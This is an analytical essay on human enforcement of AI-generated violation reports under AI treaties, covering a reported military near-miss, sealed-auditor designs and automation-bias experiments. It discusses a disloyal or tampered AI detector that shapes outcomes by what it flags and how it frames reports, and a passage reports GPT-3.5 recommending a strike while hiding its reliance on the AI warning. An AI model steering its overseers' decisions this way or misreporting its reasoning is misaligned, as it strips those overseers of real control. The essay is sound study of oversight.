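# Automation bias and framing when humans enforce on an AI detector's reports

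## Machines that report violations and humans who decide

Agreements that restrict a dangerous technology need some way to detect violations. One proposal for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to have an AI system look for violations and report them, while people in a government or an international body decide how to respond, including any penalty. This is expected to reduce how much the parties must trust the AI system, since it cannot punish anyone. The main objection is that people may simply approve whatever the system reports, which would in effect leave the decision to the system.

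### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. The report, which circulated across the military, described a Chinese vessel in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

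Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN's story, which relied on anonymous sources. Four people familiar with the episode described plans to intercept the vessel. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were already in the air. Only just before the planned operation did officials look more closely at the intelligence report, discover that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and call the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

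According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the wrong identification. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), and commanders treated this one as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They learned that a chatbot had been involved only when someone looked into how the report was produced.

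CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was headed. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government tool. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, but in their letter they rely on public reporting and refer only to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a falsehood that an AI system generates and presents as fact. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material they released does not independently establish the failure. The public evidence therefore consists of accounts from one news organisation's sources, which other outlets have retold.

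If the account is right, it supports both sides of the argument about human enforcement. People had the power to act and used it to stop a mistake that an automatic system would have carried through, but they got as far as launching aircraft before anyone examined the basis of the claim. A single near miss doesn't show how often such checks succeed, because errors that nobody catches are not reported as errors. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) relates that, according to one of CNN's sources, hallucinations of this type were not isolated incidents in the intelligence community, but it gives no number.

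The episode also differs from the proposed arrangement for treaties because a human analyst stood between the chatbot and the commanders and could have caught the mistake at the start. An AI system that monitors an agreement might send its findings straight to the people who act on them.

### Why separate detection from enforcement

The *detector* is the AI system that looks for violations and reports them, and the *decider* is the person or body with the formal power to act. The detector *flags* a case when it selects the case for a *violation report*, a statement that a party broke a rule, with any evidence, confidence figure or advice that accompanies it. Only flagged cases reach the decider.

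The two roles are separated because, if one AI system both monitored data centres and could cut off their power, any mistaken finding would immediately cause a shutdown. Before accepting such a system, a government would also have to trust its accuracy, its ability to choose proportionate penalties, and its loyalty. A disloyal system would deliberately report falsely, either because a rival had tampered with it or because training had given it aims its developers did not intend.

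A faulty or disloyal detector that has no power to punish can do harm by itself in only two ways: it can send a false report or fail to report a real violation. Human enforcement offers protection against false reports, because a person can refuse to act on them. It offers no comparable protection against unreported violations, because the person gets no report to review. So even on its supporters' terms, the arrangement mostly guards against wrongful punishment, and a party more worried about undetected cheating gains much less from it.

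### Two designs for an AI detector

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways that countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They do not cover enforcement. Many of the mechanisms are physical, such as inspectors counting chips in a data centre. In another, an AI system that both countries trust runs evaluations (tests of what a model can do) on a model that one of them wants to keep secret.

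A country that wants to know whether its rival's model exceeds an agreed limit would like to examine the model directly. The rival will refuse, because anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has in effect taken the model. A mutually trusted AI system could examine the weights and reveal only the answer to the agreed question. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this very useful but dependent on favourable developments in AI technology. They also list difficulties that any such evaluation faces: ensuring that the tested model is the one in use, that neither side can steal secrets during the test, and that the test measures what it is supposed to.

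This design is in some tension with the hope of needing less trust, because it assumes an AI system that both rivals already trust. Separating reporting from deciding does not create that trust. It does mean that if the trust is misplaced, the result is a wrongful report rather than a wrongful penalty.

The other design, set out in a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya, places a sealed auditor inside the data centre. In rough outline, every file that leaves the building passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that copies the light signal and has no electronics in which to hide a trick. A computer belonging to the rival country receives one copy and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file and reveals nothing of its contents. The computer sends only the hash back to its own country, where officials pick outputs to audit thousands of times a day,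 at random or on any other basis. For each output, the owner of the data centre must place the original input, the model weights and other necessary files in a sealed room on site.

Inside the room, the auditing computer repeats the calculation, compares the fingerprints and checks whether the content complies with the agreement. The last check would probably require an AI system, since it involves reading and judging text. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, covering whether the content complied and whether the inputs reproduced the output. If an audit fails, the next step depends on the treaty. A neutral third party's computer might examine the same files, or a team might travel to the site to analyse them in person.

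Random audits can put an upper limit on the share of traffic that breaks the rules. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean audits therefore give 95% confidence that violations make up less than 1% of the traffic, and ten thousand lower that limit to 0.03%. These limits don't depend on the size of the data centre.

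The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it reviews. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the bound on cheating becomes 3/(*dn*). An auditor that misses half the violations therefore raises the bound after 300 clean audits from 1% to 2%. If a disloyal auditor always passes a certain kind of violation, *d* is zero for that kind, and clean audits put no upper bound on its frequency, however many there are.

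The Chinese ship case helps show a weakness that the two designs share. US officials could stop the boarding because they had access to the intelligence behind the report. A decider who holds only a signed verdict has no such access. This is deliberate, because secrecy makes the arrangement acceptable to the country under inspection. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the AI researcher Tian Feng recommends the traditional intelligence discipline of checking information against multiple sources. A sealed auditor makes this difficult until the treaty lets people into the room. Other sources would have to come from outside the room, and Scher and Thiergart propose some, including whistleblower programs and interviews with staff.

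### False alarms, missed violations and base rates

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a report of a violation that did not happen. A *missed violation* is a violation that the detector did not flag. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, so the parties have to decide which error is worse.

A decider's trust in a report should also depend on the *base rate*, the share of monitored cases that are real violations. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 computing jobs, of which 100 break the agreement, a base rate of one in a thousand. If it flags 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful jobs, it will report 90 real violations and raise 999 false alarms. Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 reports that reach the decider is true. A decider who approved them all would punish about eleven innocent parties for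 each guilty one, even though the detector classifies about 99% of jobs correctly.

The person deciding sees only the jobs the detector reports. Checking those reports takes work but can expose the 999 false alarms. The 10 missed violations are among the nearly 99,000 unflagged jobs, so checking the reports more carefully will not reveal them.

### Formal and real authority

The most useful terms for the objection come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. The paper distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. When a minister signs whatever the department drafts, the minister has formal authority but the department has real authority.

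In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent can propose one. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so a principal who knows nothing about them will not choose one on her own. With effort, the principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal learns, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it if their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing. The agent thus controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the principal always keeps the right to decide.

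In treaty enforcement, the decider is the principal and the detector is the agent. If deciders investigate one report in ten themselves and the detector always has a finding to offer, then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the detector has real authority over nine reports in ten. For those nine, the quality of the result depends on how well the detector's findings serve the decider's purposes, which the decider had hoped not to have to take on trust. By this measure, human enforcement reduces the need to trust the detector only to the extent that people investigate reports themselves.

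In the model, the principal accepts the proposal because accepting is her best option given what she knows. No one has to be lazy or biased for this to happen. The model leaves out a detector's ability to keep a case from coming up at all.

### The objection in three premises

The objection to relying on human enforcement can now be put as an argument:

1. Deciders defer to violation reports. They approve nearly all of them, including some that the available evidence would show to be wrong.
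2. The detector selects what deciders see, because a case that it does not flag never comes before them.
3. The detector frames what deciders see, through the order and wording of the report, the confidence figure, the comparisons, the explanation and the recommended action.

If all three hold, real authority lies with the detector, while the deciders keep formal authority. The parties must then trust the detector almost as much as if it could impose penalties itself, so separating detection from enforcement does little to reduce the trust they need.

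Most discussion focuses on deference, particularly automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. But selection and framing could give the detector control even if people never deferred to it. For example, if two countries each commit fifty violations and the detector flags forty by the first and none by the second, deciders who reopen every file and judge every report correctly will still impose forty deserved penalties on the first country and none on the second.

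Framing can influence even people who carefully check a detector's report. Suppose they confirm that a company trained a model with more computing power than the agreement allows. One report might describe the breach as 3% over the limit, and another as the company's fourth in a year. Both descriptions are accurate, but they may well lead to different penalties. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a related concern, that AI used throughout nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on to understand events.

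So reducing deference is not enough. Training deciders to be sceptical might lead them to reject more false reports, but it would not show them the cases the detector left out. The sealed auditor partly addresses selection, because officials rather than the machine choose which outputs to audit, although the machine still determines which audits come back as failures. Deference is also harder to judge than the first premise suggests, because approving nearly all of a detector's reports could be sensible if the detector is more accurate than the people who would check it.

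## Automation bias and justified reliance on a machine

Relying on a machine can be sensible, but when it is a mistake, psychologists call it automation bias. They developed the idea by studying airline pilots, who sometimes made errors by following cockpit computers when their own instruments would have revealed the problem.

### What counts as automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early research. *Automation Bias*, their study with colleagues of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, applies the term to errors that people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The two types of error are *commission errors*, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice, and *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

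An official who approves sanctions based on a false violation report, despite having an inspection record that contradicts it, makes a commission error. Ignoring electricity bills that point to an undeclared data centre, because the detector has reported nothing, is an omission error. Only someone with information from outside the detector can make an omission error.

The definition assumes that evidence against the machine was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction. The pilot may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict the instruction, but not if nothing contradicts it. They count evidence as available only if a person with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction, and exclude information that heavy workload or poor design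 makes inaccessible in practice.

A treaty official who receives only a signed verdict from a sealed auditor has no contrary evidence to neglect, and so cannot show automation bias even by approving every verdict within seconds. The machine's verdicts would still determine the outcome, so the absence of automation bias does not prove that officials are deciding anything.

Definitions in law and policy are looser. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this wording as convenient for lawyers but scientifically simplified, and notes that the Act names no other cognitive bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also defines automation bias as a tendency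 to over-rely on automated systems. "Over-rely" implies that some amount of reliance would be right, but neither definition gives a way to work out how much.

### The 1999 flight-simulation experiment

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same simulated cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to make this comparison directly. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, since the number of participants and the error rates match.

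Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid was imperfect and told everyone that the gauges and map were always accurate.

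The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission error rate of 65%, although the instruments contradicted every one. They missed 2.44 of the six events that had no prompt, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%.

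Even so, the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aided students got about 11 more of the 88 routine events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. If students behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they would not be in an aircraft or a sanctions committee.

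The students believed the aid made mistakes, estimating that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), but they answered that question after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

To find out whether people ignore contrary evidence or fail to look for it, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario. A computer reported a fire in one engine, the gauges indicated that the other was failing, and the students had to choose which to shut down. They made the choice 18 times, with the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport varied. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded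 that the students in the simulator had probably not checked their instruments before acting. But the scenario also removed the joystick and the time pressure, so it does not isolate the effect of showing people the evidence.

Professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterward, they said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

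### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

Automation bias overlaps with *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little and so detecting fewer of its malfunctions than a person working manually would. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Complacency describes how closely someone watches the system, whereas automation bias describes the decision they make. The missed events in the simulator fit both descriptions.

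Giving each official in a review office fewer duties might solve complacency without eliminating automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even among people with a single task, such as interpreting heart traces.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate, known as the weight of advice:

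weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an inspector thinks a company used 40% of its permitted computing power, the detector reports 60%, and the inspector settles on 50%. The inspector has moved half of the way to the detector's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. Even an inspector who examines all the evidence may anchor on the detector's number and end up too close to it.

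Most people reasonably accept a laboratory's blood test without repeating it, because the laboratory has a good record and they have no better evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can also be rational, particularly when it reliably outperforms people on a task that they cannot check or could check only very slowly. They also mention the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm err reject its advice even though it is more accurate than they are. Someone who treated a detector's reports this way would appear to be exercising good independent judgment but would let real violations go.

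### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking available evidence against it. They regard this as negligence when the stakes are high, because the person had a duty to check. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating its judgment as more credible simply because it comes from a machine.

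They cite the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as an example of the strong form. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their earlier judgment. The change improved the answer in 29 cases and made it worse in 38.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a machine is excessive when it exceeds what the machine's performance warrants, however confident or doubtful the person feels. This is their answer to the objection that experts who doubt their own estimates are right to trust a good adviser. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, but defers to an AI system that labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too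 few such applicants. He therefore has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, and his doubts about his own judgement do not excuse deferring to it.

The reply works for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists, who had no such warning. If an adviser is right in 60% of disagreements, following it is the better policy, but this will replace a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 40%. It is a mistake to count those cases as bias, because the decision to follow the adviser was reasonable even though the answer turned out to be wrong.

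One of the paper's two moral arguments concerns the operator's autonomy. A radiologist who recognises warning signs of cancer but discharges the patient because the software classified the growth as benign acts against her own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument is weaker when she is unsure. In that case, they look at whether her trust falls as the software's errors accumulate. If it never does, she may have stopped revising her beliefs. They also blame institutions that make staff write a long justification for disagreeing with the software but none for agreeing, because those staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

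The other argument concerns the people the decision affects. In the debate over autonomous weapons, many hold that a human should judge whether there are sufficient reasons to use force against particular people. An operator who has seen contrary evidence and says only that the system is usually right has given a reason to trust the system, but no reason that concerns those people. Jovchevski and colleagues consider an error made this way more troubling than the same error made by a machine that was openly given the authority to decide.

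The second argument matters more for treaty enforcement, because a country facing sanctions has little stake in an official's autonomy but a large one in whether anybody considered its case. There is also a practical reason not to rely on a detector's record. Past accuracy is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, which tend to recur at a fairly steady rate, but much weaker evidence about a detector that a rival has tampered with, which could report accurately for years and then falsely in the one case that matters to the rival.

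### When a report justifies action

How much people should rely on a report depends on the probability that it is true and on the harm each possible mistake would cause. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 sites, of which 100 are violating an agreement. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant sites. It will produce 90 true reports and 99 false ones, so each report has about a 48% chance of being true (90/189).

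The odds give the same result. Before any report, the odds that a site is in violation are 1 to 99. A violating site is 90 times as likely to produce a report as an innocent one (90% versus 1%), so a report raises the odds to 90 to 99. The report is strong evidence, but violations are so rare that a reported site is still slightly more likely to be innocent.

Now let *p* be the probability of a violation, *F* the cost of acting wrongly, and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real violation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which gives the rule:

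act when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a report with a 48% chance of being true is just below it. If punishing an innocent party is four times as bad as letting a violation pass, the threshold rises to 80%. If letting a violation pass is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%, and officials should act on all 189 reports even though more than half are false. Officials who approve every report may therefore be applying the rule correctly.

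The threshold also depends on the action. An unnecessary inspection takes some of the inspected party's time and may reveal some of its secrets, whereas an unnecessary shutdown could set its work back by months. The same 48% report may be enough to justify an inspection but far from enough to justify a penalty.

Checking is worthwhile when it could change the decision. Suppose investigators interview staff at every reported site, and the interviews support 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. They would support 72 true reports and about 10 false ones, which raises the probability of a violation at those sites to 88%. At the remaining sites, with 18 true reports and about 89 false ones, the probability falls to 17%. Without the interviews, deciders with an 80% threshold would have acted on no reports, and deciders with a 20% threshold would have acted on all 189. Both should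 now act on the 82 that the interviews support. This calculation assumes the interviews are independent of the detector, but an investigator who has already read its report may interpret ambiguous answers as confirming it.

In practice nobody will know these quantities precisely. Violations of a new agreement may be too rare or too well hidden for anyone to estimate the base rate. This matters because in the earlier example of computing jobs, with the same error rates but a lower base rate, only about one report in twelve was true. Governments will also disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, since a country under suspicion has reason to emphasise *F* and its rival has reason to emphasise *M*. The error rates are uncertain too, because tests carried out before someone tampered with a detector would not show how it performs afterwards.

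### Why agreement rates prove nothing

How often people agree with a machine is not enough to identify a *rubber stamp*, an approval that a person would have given whether or not the report was right. Suppose a detector sends 100 reports, of which 5 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects those 5 and a reviewer who rejects 5 at random both agree with the detector 95% of the time.

| Reviewer | Agreement with detector | Wrong reports rejected, of 5 | Right reports rejected, of 95 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
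|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the 5 wrong reports | 95% | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects 5 at random (average) | 95% | 0.25 | 4.75 | 90.5 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The random reviewer has a 77% chance of missing all five wrong reports, and on average makes more mistakes than someone who approves everything. A treaty body that told its officials to reject at least 5% of reports to prove their independence could easily make its decisions worse.

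A better test is whether the human rejects wrong reports more often than right ones. The first reviewer rejects 100% of the wrong reports and none of the right ones. The random reviewer rejects 5% of each, and the third rejects none. The last two fail this override test because their approval is no evidence that a report is right.

Applying the test requires many decisions and some way of knowing which reports were wrong. Researchers know this in an experiment because they chose the errors, but it is harder to know outside the laboratory. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias occurred, and that for some legal decisions the only correct answer is the result of another legal procedure. They suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the recorded times of decisions. An approval within five seconds suggests that nobody checked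 the report, but a report approved after an hour may also have gone unchecked.

When a detector is accurate, its reviewers are particularly hard to assess because they have few errors to catch. A reviewer who can spot 20% of wrong reports has about a one-in-three chance of rejecting none of five wrong reports, which is the same result as someone who never checks.

A reviewer can also pass the test without improving the outcome. If 95 of every 100 reports are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer does better than approving everything only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong report as a right one. A reviewer who rejects 3 of the 5 wrong reports and 5 of the 95 right ones passes easily but makes 93 correct decisions, while approving everything would make 95. That reviewer is still worth having if acting on a wrong report is at least twice as bad as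 failing to act on a right one.

By this standard, even the students in the 1999 experiment were not rubber stamps. They declined to follow about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions and failed to respond correctly to only about 6% of its right ones. But they handled about 85 of the 94 events correctly, fewer than the 88 they would have handled correctly by obeying every instruction.

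## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice

Experimenters can measure deference by planting a wrong report and seeing who acts on it. Since the early cockpit studies, researchers have done this with nuclear warnings, aircraft identification and medical images. Some found that people follow a machine's wrong advice, and others found that people trust a machine less than they trust a human. These results seem to conflict partly because some studies compared machine advice with no advice, while others compared it with the same advice from a person.

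### A false warning in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration* describes the experiment whose task most resembles responding to a violation alarm. The experiment was part of an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarised on the EA Forum, a website associated with the effective altruism movement. The 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

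One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also read risk assessments that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, but Tao controlled the content. The assessments were reliable in all four practice crises for one of these groups, and included one obvious false alarm for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

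| AI's record in the four practice crises | Participants who struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| Reliable throughout | 31.4% |
| One false alarm | 9.1% |

These percentages and the total of 113 fit only one set of whole numbers: launches by 3 of 34 people without AI, 11 of 35 whose AI had always been reliable, and 4 of 44 who had seen it fail. The effect of the reliable AI therefore comes from about eight extra launches. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups runs from 5 to 41 percentage points, so the AI probably increased launches, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

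More than two-thirds of participants declined to launch even when their adviser had never been wrong. That is well short of the near-universal approval the objection assumes. But a false warning more than tripled the share of people willing to attack, so a country under suspicion would still have reason to worry.

The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so Tao can't rule out that a credible human analyst would have swayed participants just as much. If so, "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect. Either way, participants acted on a report that the evidence in front of them did not support, which matters more for treaty enforcement than what the effect is called. Replacing the detector with human inspectors might not solve the problem, because the people deciding whether to enforce might defer to them too.

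Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and there was only one test crisis. Tao also notes that real decision-makers might defer less, because they might put more effort into a decision with real consequences and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they might defer more because they would be under greater stress and a real system might analyse thousands of indicators instead of 25. They might also have worked with the system for years without seeing it fail, whereas the participants had seen it succeed only four times.

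Tao ran the same experiment on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI's advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation omitted the AI's warning and described the indicators themselves as alarming. Both models are several generations old, and ten runs are very few, but the result is a reason for caution about having a second AI system review the detector's reports. Tao recommends training such systems differently and running them so that neither sees the other's output.

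### The effect of having seen the machine fail

After a single false alarm during practice, participants launched about as often as people with no AI. Tao concludes that the false alarm led them to evaluate the AI's output more critically, and recommends showing operators simulated failures during training.

Participants who saw the AI fail may have started ignoring its warnings altogether rather than becoming more discerning. An experimenter could tell the difference by adding a crisis in which the AI's warning was justified but the indicators were ambiguous. Discerning participants would still give the warning some weight, while dismissive ones would ignore it. Tao's comparison used only an unjustified warning, which both groups would reject. It therefore shows that seeing a failure reduced wrongful launches, but not that participants would pass the override test by rejecting wrong reports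 more often than right ones.

Other research also suggests that a perfect record encourages deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A very good detector would rarely make errors, but the people acting on its reports would be less prepared for them.

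Officials might also go a long time without seeing an error. If one report in 20 is wrong, an official who handles ten reports has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. If one report in 100 is wrong, the chance is 90%. To notice an error at all, the official would also have to find out which reports were wrong. Tao's participants learned the truth after every practice crisis, but an official who approves sanctions may never learn whether the violation happened, especially if the accused country would deny it either way.

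### Knowledge of AI and confidence in one's own judgment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds.

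After most answers, an adviser recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and only people with a lot of experience learn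 when to doubt it.

The evidence for the last part of the curve is weak because the sample included few experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions in the AI knowledge quiz correctly. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. A person who changes 16% of answers could therefore be using the advice better or worse than one who changes 25%.

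Among people who did poorly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn counted how often they switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often the reverse. About 50% of these switches were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with more. This suggests that knowledge helped them choose which advice to accept, which the overall rate of switching does not measure.

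Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. Switching more after a poor practice score is sensible if the adviser is competent. On average, participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

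Participants were also somewhat more likely to accept advice from an adviser described as extensively tested. But Horowitz and Kahn assigned right and wrong recommendations at random under both descriptions, so the description did not predict accuracy.

When the adviser had extensive testing and training, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they did so more often for the AI. The results therefore do not show a general preference for machines. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than an analyst who is still learning.

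### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main analysis, they used only the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

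The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages seem low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

So the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. The real difference may be larger, because advice can only mislead people who would otherwise have been right, and the cadets would probably have been right more often without it. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public.

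The reason the cadets did better is much less clear. Cadets study military technology and receive some instruction in AI, which Kahn and colleagues consider a possible explanation but did not test. The members of the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become more widely used. The cadets were also volunteers from one American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

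The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because nobody measured the cadets before and after training. In the article, Horowitz calls their training "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows what training could achieve.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. They say they selected only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, would produce about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore appears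 to count people who were right from the start, received advice that agreed with them, and kept their answer. These people did not reject the advice, so the 45% figure is poor evidence of distrust.

Like the public, the cadets treated AI and human advisers much the same, changing 6.5% of answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. The description of testing affected them more. They changed 8.5% of answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That would be true in real life if testing predicted accuracy, but in the experiment the description did not predict whether the advice was accurate.

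The experiment measured only commission errors. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so the design could not show whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no warning.

### When people trust a machine less than a person

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments on a close replica of a real AI system that helps decide which targets to strike. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than deference, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians or their property).

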